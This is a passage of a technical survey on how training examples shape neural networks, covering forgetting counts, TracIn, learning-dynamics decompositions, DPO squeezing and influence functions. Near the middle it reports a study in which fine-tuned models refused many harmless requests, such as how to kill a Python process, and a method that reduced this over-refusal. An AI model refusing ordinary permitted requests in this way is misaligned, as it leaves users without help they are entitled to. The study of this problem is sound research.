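| Forgetting count | Toneva and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 35% | less than 0.2 points lower |
| Early error (EL2N) | *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* | CIFAR-10 | 50% | slightly higher |
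| Early error (EL2N) | *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* | CIFAR-100 | 25% | about none |
| Variability | Swayamdipta and colleagues | WinoGrande | 67% | 79.7% to 78.7% |

Toneva and colleagues' network reached 96% test accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10. Removing photographs at random lowered accuracy quickly, so the choice of examples mattered. On WinoGrande, training on a random third of the data gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the most variable third. On a separate, independently collected set of puzzles, training on the most variable third gave 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset.

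Keeping only the most difficult examples can hurt training. When *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out the roughly 500 images with the highest scores, and more when some labels were wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training failed when they trained on only the most ambiguous examples and used less than about a quarter of WinoGrande. Replacing a few of these examples with easy ones fixed the problem.

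Forgetting counts gave mixed results in later comparisons. Swayamdipta and colleagues used them as a baseline on WinoGrande. Training on the most frequently forgotten third of the examples gave 75.5% accuracy, better than training on a random third. On the separate set of puzzles, it gave 84.8%, slightly worse than the random third's 85.6%.

All these experiments use small datasets that the network sees many times. They also measure the effect of removing thousands of examples together, so they do not show the effect of removing any single one.

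### Gradient lengths before training

The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also claimed, more surprisingly, that gradient lengths could identify the important examples at initialization, before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate implementation. The errors at epoch 20 worked as reported, but gradient lengths at initialization did no better than choosing at random, and in the separate implementation they did worse.

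Kirsch had suspected that these lengths mostly measure the size of the input, meaning the length of the list of pixel values. The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single layer of weights. There, the gradient's length is the length of the error times the length of the input:

$$\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert = \lVert p - y \rVert \cdot \lVert x \rVert$$

An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1, so the error vector has a length of about 0.95 for every photograph. The length of the gradient therefore differs between photographs only because of the size of the input. Kirsch found a strong correlation between gradient length and input size in real networks as well.

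A bug in Flax, the software library used for the experiments, caused the original result. A request for the checkpoint at step 0 returned the latest checkpoint instead, because the code treated 0 as if no step had been given. The scores "at initialization" therefore came from trained networks. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but the experiments were not rerun before publication. The current version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* withdraws the claim, which settles the dispute. Gradient lengths measured after some training remain useful, and Kirsch found that they rank examples in much the same way as early errors and forgetting counts.

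### Forgetting after a switch of data

In an ordinary run, the network keeps returning to each example, which repairs much of what it forgets. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, took the examples away. They split the training set into two random halves, trained a network on one half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the other half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded two times:

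- the learning time, which is the epoch from which the network always got it right during training on the first half
- the forgetting time, which is the epoch from which the network always got it wrong during training on the second half

The network forgot mislabeled examples quickly. The second half contains many correctly labeled pictures that resemble a mislabeled one, and training on them moves the network's prediction for that picture back toward the true class. An example of a rare kind has few similar examples in the second half, so the network's prediction for it changes more slowly. In the language experiment, a BERT model soon forgot the film review "Lacks depth", which was labeled "positive".

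Learning time and forgetting time reflect different properties of an example. Maini and colleagues built a dataset from CIFAR-100 in which some kinds of picture had 500 examples and others as few as 32. The network learned the rarer kinds later, but forgetting times hardly differed between rare and common kinds. When they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, many of the photographs took as long to learn as mislabeled examples, but the network did not forget the photographs as fast.

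Maini and colleagues also gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and tested how well each record identified them. Each score below is the chance that a record ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Record | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 |
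| Share of epochs right, first half | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total confidence, first half | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time, second half | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The forgetting count did worse than guessing at finding mislabeled examples on CIFAR-100. Maini and colleagues suspect that the network often learns these examples so late that it has little time left to forget them. In the noisy-label test of Toneva and colleagues, by contrast, mislabeled photographs had the highest counts. The two groups used different training procedures. Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs, stopping sooner if the network had fitted every example, while Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

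On CIFAR-10, adding up the network's confidence over an ordinary run worked slightly better than forgetting time alone, although the paper claims that forgetting time beat every record from the first half on all datasets. But this sum did much worse on Imagenette, another set of photographs, where it scored 0.786 against 0.931 for forgetting time. Combining learning and forgetting was best or joint best on all five image datasets.

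Forgetting time was also more stable across seeds than learning time, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.52. But it depends on the learning rate for the second half. A large network can learn the new data without forgetting the old if the rate is very small, and may forget everything if the rate is very large.

### Single strings in language models

Text often has several reasonable continuations, so recording only whether each prediction was right or wrong suits language models poorly. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) instead compares a model's predictions with how often each token followed a given string of tokens in its training data. A model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible training loss by predicting exactly these frequencies. The distance between the model's predictions and these frequencies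 is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 if the two distributions match perfectly and 1 if they do not overlap.

Izzo tracked this distance for individual strings across the checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Some strings settled early, some went up and down throughout, and others never improved. Slow, steady improvement in every string would suggest that the model gathers a little general knowledge from each example, while sudden improvement in a few strings at a time would suggest that it memorizes them one by one. Neither explanation fits the curves by itself. Pythia's later checkpoints are too far apart to show whether a string improved between them in one jump or in many small steps.

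The distances fluctuated much more in the 70-million-weight model than in the 12-billion-weight model. Izzo relates this difference to evidence that the gradients of different examples interfere more in small models. In the large model, strings whose distances ended near 0 or 1 mostly had steady curves, while those that ended in between fluctuated more.

Two kinds of string stayed unstable even in the largest model. The first kind was rare but predictable, such as lines from a program's error report. If a string has only one continuation in the data, the distance is 1 minus the probability that the model gives that token. The exact string appears too rarely for the model to memorize it, but similar text keeps moving the probability within the middle of its range, so the distance keeps changing too. The second kind was more common, but the model still fitted it badly at the end of training.

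A curve can be steady even when the model has not learned the string. For example, the string "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the data. Many words could follow it, and the largest model gave almost no probability to the one that did, so the distance was 1.00. For such strings the distance stays near 1 throughout training, much as the forgetting count stays at zero for an example the network never learns.

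The largest model did not fit all frequent strings well. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, it did worse on those with many possible continuations. The rank correlation between the spread of the continuations and the final distance was 0.81. The model did better on longer strings of this type.

At single checkpoints, the models with 410 million and 2.8 billion weights gave almost all the probability to one meaningless token when predicting short strings, then recovered. Someone who compared only two checkpoints could mistake this for lasting forgetting. The average training loss might not reveal the problem, because short strings make up a small part of the data.

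The steadier curves at 12 billion weights may not be due to size alone, because Pythia's developers set the initial weights of the two largest models incorrectly. Izzo's strings also differ from training examples in the usual sense. The best-fitted one occurs about 7.2 million times, and its curve reflects all those occurrences together.

### The learning rate changes the record

Whether an example looks easy or hard depends partly on how the network is trained. In *How Learning Rates Shape Neural Network Focus*, Lobacheva, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ranked examples by their loss in networks trained at different learning rates. The networks used their capacity on different parts of the data and differed in how well they performed on new examples. This pattern held across architectures and datasets.

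*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) suggests a reason. It reports that networks that start at a very small learning rate tend toward learning all features at once and generalize poorly, while the best range of rates leads to a small set of features that matter most for the task. An example that depends on a feature outside that set could then be easy at a small rate and hard at a better one, though neither result establishes this for particular examples.

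Maini and colleagues found that networks trained with the Adam optimizer learned examples of different difficulty at about the same time, which makes learning time much less informative. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Less Is More in the Long Tail* that a score computed once does not reflect later changes in the model. Their system for medical scans keeps a history of how stable its predictions are and uses it to order the training examples from easy to hard.

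### Effects on other examples

A record of an example's loss does not show which examples changed it. In the two-weight model from the first section, a step on the input (1, 0) lowered the loss on (1, 1) before the model had trained on (1, 1). The log for (1, 1) would show that drop without identifying (1, 0) as the cause, and the log for (1, 0) would show only the drop in its own loss.

Forgetting counts alone cannot show how examples affect one another, so Toneva and colleagues also changed the training. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained on the two groups in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. The network stayed almost as accurate on the unforgettable photographs while it trained on the forgettable ones, but it lost much of its accuracy on the forgettable photographs while it trained on the unforgettable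 ones. It therefore learned most of what it needed for the unforgettable group from the forgettable group, but not the reverse. The experiment did not measure the effect of any single photograph.

The records also differ from retraining in which examples they identify as memorized. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* finds no correlation between Feldman and Zhang's memorization estimates for CIFAR-100 and either forgetting counts or the two early scores. A photograph can be hard throughout training even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it.

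## Following an example's gradient from update to update

The inner-product rule from the first section can estimate which examples caused a change in loss, which a log of losses does not show. Applying the rule to every update in a run gives a running estimate of each example's effect on a query.

### Adding up the steps

The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced. Its exact form assumes that the run trains on one example at a time. Each update then changes the query's loss by a definite amount, and TracIn credits that change to the example behind the update. The score of $z$ is the total over all the steps that used it:

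$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\text{exact}}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big[\ell(w_t,q) - \ell(w_{t+1},q)\big]$$

where $z_t$ is the example at step $t$. The scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run. When the two-weight model trained on (1, 0) with target 1 and then with target −1, the loss on the query (1, 1) went from 0.5 to 0.405 to 0.510. The first example scores 0.095 and the second −0.105. Their sum is −0.010, and the loss did rise by 0.010 overall.

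The exact form is impractical because one has to choose the query before training or replay the whole run. It also fails for batches, since there is no obvious way to divide one change in loss among the examples that caused it together. The inner-product rule gets around this, because it gives each example in a batch of $b$ its own term:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_z(t)\cdot g_q(t)$$

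Here $g_z(t)$ and $g_q(t)$ are the gradients of the two losses at the weights $w_t$. The formula still requires the weights from every step that used $z$. Garima and colleagues therefore compute the inner products only at $k$ saved checkpoints, from steps $t_1$ to $t_k$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\text{checkpoint}}(z,q) = \eta_1\, g_z(t_1)\cdot g_q(t_1) + \dots + \eta_k\, g_z(t_k)\cdot g_q(t_k)$$

The shortcut assumes that, between checkpoints, the run visits each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. It replaces the gradient at the step that used the example with the gradient at the next checkpoint. The table shows the calculation for two training examples, A and B, with invented inner products.

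| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Inner product, A | Contribution, A | Inner product, B | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | −3.0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | | 0.00 |

B has the same score as an example that never affected the query, although its effect was larger than A's at every checkpoint. The scores also depend on which checkpoints are included. Without checkpoint 1, B scores 0.30 and A scores 0.20. Such reversals could occur in practice, since *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that influence can change sign during training.

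Garima and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from the part of training where the loss falls steadily, because the loss fluctuates early on and the gradients after convergence are too small to add much. On handwritten digits, they found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did.

The checkpoint formula estimates how much $z$ would have lowered the query's loss if the run had trained on it at each checkpoint. It does not use any record of when, or whether, the run trained on $z$, so one can compute it even for a photograph that was never in the dataset. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model trained on an item.

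### Choosing layers

Gradients over all the weights of a large network take a lot of time and memory. For CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, Garima and colleagues used only the last layer. There the inner product splits into two smaller ones:

$$g_z\cdot g_q = (e_z\cdot e_q)\,(h_z\cdot h_q)$$

Here $e$ is the error in the network's output and $h$ is the layer's input. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has two million weights, but this calculation needs only vectors of length 2,000 and 1,000. But the score leaves out everything that an example changes in the earlier layers.

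Another shortcut is to compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. For ImageNet, Garima and colleagues reduced each gradient to 1,472 numbers and used three checkpoints. One can store the training set's compressed gradients in advance and search them for the best matches to each new query.

Only some of the matches were expected. For a photograph of a church, the opponents included castles. For a chameleon, they included an agama, which is a similar lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Garima and colleagues had first removed the training examples that the network misclassified. These examples have large gradients, which make them strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries, so they can fill the top of an unfiltered list.

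### Self-influence and wrong labels

If the query is the training example itself, each inner product becomes the squared length of the gradient, so the score, $\sum_i \eta_i \lVert g_z(t_i)\rVert^2$, is never negative. A mislabeled example should score high because only its own gradient pushes the network toward its label, while the other examples push the network away from that label.

Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing 10% of the labels to the wrong answer that a trained network found most likely. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. When they ranked all the examples by self-influence, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The top 20% from two earlier methods, influence functions and representer points, contained less than half, and a random ranking would have found 20%. The influence functions used only the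 last layer, as TracIn did, so the result does not show how influence functions would have done on the whole network.

The network eventually fitted 99.6% of the altered training set, including most of the wrong labels. An example that the network fits well has a small gradient, so using only the final checkpoint could miss many of the mislabeled examples. The mislabeled examples near the top of the ranking also differed between checkpoints. The 30th had a larger share of mislabeled deer and frogs there, and the 150th had more trucks.

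Researchers still use self-influence this way. *DiffInf* (2026) uses it to look for wrong labels on photographs of faces, though its version includes the Hessian. The method assumes that mislabeled examples still have large gradients near convergence, which is doubtful if the network has memorized them.

TracIn's self-influence also differs from leave-one-out self-influence. Two identical, difficult photographs would both have large gradients early in training, and therefore high TracIn scores, even if the network could learn either one's label from the other.

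### Three factors in a changed prediction

TracIn reduces each step to a single number. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, instead followed the probability of every class, and split the change from one step into three factors. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the form that Ren later used, a step on a training example with input $x_z$ and label $y_z$ changes the log-probabilities for a query input $x_q$ by

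$$\Delta \log p(x_q) \approx -\eta\; A(x_q)\; K(x_q,x_z)\; \big(p(x_z)-y_z\big)$$

The error signal, $p(x_z)-y_z$, is the network's prediction for the training example minus the example's label. The length of this vector gives the EL2N score. The error signal sets the direction of the push and much of its strength, and it shrinks to zero as the network learns the label.

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the two inputs are in terms of the network's gradients. Each entry is the inner product of one class score's gradient on the query and one class score's gradient on the training example. If the entries are near zero, the step hardly changes the query's scores.

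The matrix $A$ depends on the current prediction for the query. It subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each score change, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose the error signal is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the kernel doubles each entry of the error signal. The query's scores then change by (0.06, −0.04, −0.02). If its probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of these changes is 0.014, and subtracting it leaves (0.046, −0.054, −0.034). The first class's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. If that probability had already been 0.98, the same score changes would have raised it by only about 0.002.

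The three factors agree with the inner-product rule. To get the change in the query's loss, one takes the entry for its correct class and reverses the sign. The matrix $A$ then turns into the query's own error, and the result is

$$\Delta \ell(q) \approx -\eta\,\big(p(x_q)-y_q\big)^{\!\top} K(x_q,x_z)\,\big(p(x_z)-y_z\big)$$

The formula describes a single step, so predicting a whole run also requires assuming that the ranking of examples by similarity stays fairly stable. Ren checked this assumption on handwritten digits. The first 30 or so epochs were erratic. After that, the kernels still changed a lot in size, but the ranking of the digits stayed much the same.

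### The zig-zag path

The error signal changes much more during training, and Ren and colleagues use this to explain why the model's outputs for hard examples take a detour. For example, suppose the two-weight model trains on nine identical neighbors, each with input (1, 0) and target 1, and one odd example with input (1, 1) and target −1. All ten are in one batch, and the learning rate is 1. The table shows the model's output for the odd example, starting from 0.

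| Update | Push from the nine neighbors | Push from the odd example itself | Output afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | +0.18 | −0.34 | 0.54 |
| 5 | +0.14 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| 10 | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 50 | +0.002 | −0.004 | −0.98 |

All ten examples start with errors of the same size, so the nine neighbors together outweigh the odd example, and the output jumps toward their answer. The first update shrinks the neighbors' errors from 1 to 0.2 but increases the odd example's error from 1 to 1.7. The odd example now has more effect on the output than the neighbors combined, so the output moves back toward the odd example's label.

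Ren and colleagues found the same path in a small network trained on artificial data with three classes, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class. The network's predictions for easy examples moved straight to their labels. For a hard example, whose label was unlikely given its input, the prediction first approached the true probabilities and then turned toward the label. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for hard examples jumped around too much to show any pattern, but a moving average revealed the same turn.

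If the detour passes near the right answer, the averaged predictions should make better labels than the given ones. Ren tested this by training a second network on them. On a set of small photographs with 20% wrong labels, the second network reached 40.8% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for a network trained on the given labels. With no labels corrupted, the accuracies were 59.3% and 57.0%. The advantage shrank when too many labels were wrong, as expected, because the neighbors' labels are then unreliable too. Second-split forgetting also fits this account, because once Maini and colleagues removed a mislabeled example, only the pushes from its neighbors remained.

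### Fine-tuned language models

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the decomposition to language models. The query is a prompt with a possible response, and the formula adds up the effects of every token in the training response. Ren's thesis describes experiments on six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model trained on 5,000 prompts paired with responses that people had preferred. For 500 of these prompts, the experiments tracked the probability of many other responses as well.

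| Response to a given prompt | Its probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The response in the training data | rose throughout |
| A rephrasing of that response | rose, then fell |
| The training response to a different prompt | rose throughout, but more slowly |
| An ungrammatical string | fell throughout |

A rephrasing resembles the training response, so the early steps raise its probability too. But the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so any gain for the training response lowers the total for the rest. As the error signal shrinks, the upward push on the rephrasing becomes too weak to offset this loss, so its probability falls. An ungrammatical string resembles the training response so little that it gets almost no upward push.

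The training response to a different prompt gains probability from its similarity to the current example and from the updates on its own prompt. Ren suggests that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model uses a phrase from one context in another where it is false. The measurements support only the first half of that argument, because they track the probabilities of chosen responses and do not show that the models later made more such errors.

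Preference training adds steps that lower a response's probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one step penalizes the last. The step lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The second and third tokens become less likely even though the step didn't penalize them, and only the leading token becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

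Squeezing could explain why the preferred response, as well as the rejected one, often becomes less likely during DPO. In Ren's experiments, the probability of almost every tracked response fell while the probability of the tokens the model already ranked first rose, as would be expected from squeezing. However, in Ren's simplified model, raising one token and lowering another by the same amount in the same context cancels the effect. In real pairs, the contexts differ once the two responses diverge, and in a small 16-token simulation such pairs still made the predictions more concentrated.

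*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take both images and text. It attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy to reject, whose gradients can stay large even when the loss is small.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used the kernel to study why models refuse harmless requests such as "How to kill a python process". They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. All three then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The kernel similarity between these prompts and truly harmful ones was high from the start and hardly changed, so each update that taught a model to refuse harmful prompts also taught it to refuse the harmless ones.

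To reduce the overlap, Lu and colleagues first trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. The models then refused fewer harmless requests and kept most of their safety. This intervention is better evidence than the similarity alone. But the extra training used 250 prompts from XSTest, one of the five benchmarks for harmless requests, so the other four are a fairer test.

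### Influence in both directions

As the first section noted, two examples change each other's loss by the same amount, to first order. But the probabilities of individual classes can change by different amounts, because the two examples have different error signals and current predictions.

Even for the loss, the symmetry ends once curvature counts. *D$^3$* adds the next term of the expansion, with $H_q$ for the Hessian of the loss on $q$:

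$$\ell(w-\eta g_z,\,q)-\ell(w,q) \approx -\eta\, g_z\cdot g_q + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H_q\, g_z$$

The new term combines the gradient of the example used for the step with the curvature of the other example's loss, so it can change when the examples swap roles. In the first section's example, (1, 0) with target 1 and (1, 1) with target 2, the rule predicts that a step on either example lowers the other's loss by 0.2. The curvature term reduces this fall by 0.005 when the step is on (1, 0) and by 0.02 when it is on (1, 1), because the gradient of (1, 1) is longer and its step overshoots more.

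*D$^3$* uses the difference to order the training data, putting batch $i$ before batch $j$ if $i$ helps $j$ more than $j$ helps $i$. The first-order terms cancel, so the order depends entirely on curvature. In the example, the difference is 0.015 at a learning rate of 0.1 but 0.00015 at 0.01. *D$^3$* also has to approximate the Hessian for large models, and when the difference is this small, an error in the approximation can reverse the order of a pair.

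Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) map influence among all the training examples at once in *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*. In their graphs, the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$ measures how much training on $i$ affects the loss on $j$. They estimate the weights by simulating updates on batches and fitting slopes to the resulting changes in loss. Estimating the weights this way matters at scale, because a graph of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would have about 2.5 billion arrows.

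To summarize a graph, Tai and colleagues average the weights of the arrows that point to each example, then average the results over all examples. This number measures how strongly the examples affect one another's losses. Under certain assumptions it bounds how well the network does on new data, and in experiments with noisy labels it correlated strongly with test accuracy. One could therefore use it to judge a model before any test results are available. Because it is an average, it cannot identify which examples are responsible. The graphs also pass through distinct phases during training, so a graph from one checkpoint may not describe the next.

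### Other examples, the optimizer and later updates

All these methods describe one step at a time, and even within a step, each example's share of the credit can be uncertain. Suppose the first weight of the two-weight model starts at 0, and two examples in a batch each increase it by 0.1. Either change alone would lower the loss on the query (1, 1) by 0.095. Together they lower it by 0.18, which is 0.01 less than the sum. That 0.01 difference depends on both examples, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

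The choice of optimizer can reverse an example's effect. Adam divides each entry of its running-average gradient by a measure of that entry's recent size, so at the first update all weights with a nonzero gradient move by about the same amount. Suppose a training example has gradient (1, −0.1) and a query has gradient (1, 5). Their inner product is 0.5, so a step of plain SGD lowers the query's loss. Adam's first step in effect replaces the training gradient with (1, −1), which makes the inner product −4, so the loss rises.

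Garima and colleagues note that the step-by-step formula has to change for Adam. They expect the checkpoint formula to keep its form, and they used it on a model of house prices they had trained with Adam. Ren's account also leaves out momentum. In runs that use Adam or momentum, the scores are based on a step that the optimizer did not take.

Later updates cause the largest discrepancy. Suppose that the two-weight model trains once on (1, 0) with target 1 and then 50 times on the same input with target −1. TracIn's exact form attributes a 0.095 drop in the loss on (1, 1) to the first example, and no later step changes that score. But the later steps undo almost all of the first example's change to the weights, so leaving it out would have made the final loss only 0.001 higher. An estimate of the example's effect on the finished model has to propagate that change through the 50 later updates.

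## Estimating an example's effect on the finished model

One way to estimate an example's effect on the finished model is to trace how its effect on the weights carries through every later update. Another is to assume that training ends at a minimum of the total loss and calculate how far removing the example would move that minimum. The second approach is older and comes from statistics. Frank Hampel described the influence function in 1974 as a tool of robust statistics, and Dennis Cook studied how much single observations affect a linear regression. In a 1980 study, Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked with 24 observations and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

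### How far the minimum moves

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and trains on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ on each number $x$. The total loss is lowest when $w$ is the mean, which is 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so removing it changes the weight by −2.

The influence function estimates this change without finding the new minimum. Multiply the loss on example $z$ by $1+\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon=0$ is ordinary training and $\epsilon=-1$ is removal. Let $L$ be the total loss and $w(\epsilon)$ the weights that minimize it after this change. The gradient at a minimum is zero:

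$$\nabla L(w(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(w(\epsilon),z) = 0$$

Differentiating at $\epsilon=0$ gives $H\,\tfrac{dw}{d\epsilon} + g_z = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss and $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, both at the original minimum. The minimum therefore starts to move at the rate $-H^{-1}g_z$. Continuing at that rate all the way to $\epsilon=-1$ gives

$$w_{D\setminus z} - w_D \approx H^{-1}g_z, \qquad \mathrm{LOO}(z,q) \approx g_q\cdot H^{-1}g_z$$

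Koh and Liang average the loss over the $n$ examples instead of adding it up, which puts a factor of $1/n$ in front.

In the example, $H$ is 4 and the gradient of the loss on 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the predicted change is −1.5. The true change is $-6/3=-2$, because removing the 10 also removes its curvature, which lowers $H$ from 4 to 3. In a dataset of thousands, one typical example contributes little to the curvature, so this error is small.

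The formula for the effect on a query is the inner-product rule with the inverse Hessian in the middle. The same push moves the minimum a long way in a flat direction but only slightly in a steeply curved one, where the total loss on the other examples rises quickly. Koh and Liang showed the difference in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a query 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of any two images. When they included the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

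The estimates are good for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 examples with the largest estimated effects on a query, removing one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also built a faulty model of hospital readmission by leaving only four children among its 20,000 training patients. Three of the four children had been readmitted. For a child the model got wrong, those four patients were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

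The derivation also covers editing an example instead of removing it. One subtracts the edited example's gradient from the original's and multiplies the difference by the same inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang used this to make imperceptible changes to training photographs of dogs and fish. For 335 of 591 correct predictions, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped the prediction, though they retrained only the network's last layer.

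### Working without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, and inverting it takes even more work than writing it down. But the formula requires only the product $H^{-1}g_q$, which solvers compute by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient and does not require storing the matrix. The inner product of $H^{-1}g_q$ with each training example's gradient then gives that example's score for the query.

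One such solver, LiSSA, adds up a series. For a small enough number $\alpha$,

$$H^{-1} = \alpha\,\big[I + (I-\alpha H) + (I-\alpha H)^2 + \dots\big]$$

With $H=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this is $0.1\,(1+0.6+0.36+\dots)$, which adds up to ¼. LiSSA estimates each term from a small random batch. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that LiSSA often needs thousands of products for an accurate result.

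For large networks, researchers usually approximate the matrix itself. They first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights and, for the usual losses, has no negative curvature. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) then ignores interactions between layers and splits each layer's block into two small matrices. A layer's gradient is the product of its input $a$ and the gradient $d$ at its output. If the two vary independently, the block is

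$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S=\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has four trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have five million in total. To multiply a vector by the inverse, one reshapes the vector into a matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

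The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their analysis assumes that EK-FAC has found the true directions of curvature, so it omits one of the method's two sources of error.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a language model with about 1.6 million weights. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612, and fitting the matrices took 1.2 hours. Leaving out the attention layers, which hold a quarter of the weights, lowered the score to 0.523 and cut the time for each comparison by about a quarter.

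### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier. Suppose the one-weight model takes only two steps of gradient descent on all four numbers, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its weight goes from 0 to 1.6 to 2.56. At 2.56 the gradient for the 10 is −7.44, so the influence function predicts that removing the 10 would change the weight by −1.86. Repeating the two steps without the 10 gives a weight of 1.02, so the actual change is −1.54.

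The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, so that it has only one minimum. A network with more weights than examples has many minima, and retraining may end at a different one. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Slight downward curvature is worse. For example, if the curvature in one direction is −0.01, the inverse Hessian multiplies the example's gradient in that direction by −100, which both enlarges and reverses it.

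Kinks in the loss cause another problem because the loss has no second derivative there. Koh and Liang found that the estimates were much too large for a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink. Replacing the kink with a smooth curve, only when calculating the estimates, raised their correlation with the results of retraining to 0.95.

Finally, the formula does not account for the course of training. It gives the same estimate whether the model was trained on an example in the first epoch or the last, or during pretraining or fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model has partly forgotten its pretraining data, its weights do not minimize the loss on the two datasets combined.

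The usual fix for missing or negative curvature is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction by replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a network of 2,616 weights that had not converged after 500,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But after removing each image, they continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, and this keeps the second model close to the first.

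### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured what separates the estimates from real retraining. They split the discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the formula describes training on from the finished weights, while real retraining starts over.
- **Proximity:** damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights.
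- **Non-convergence:** training on from an unfinished model changes it even if no example is missing.
- **Linearization:** the formula extends a straight line from a tiny change to a full removal.
- **Solver error:** the program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

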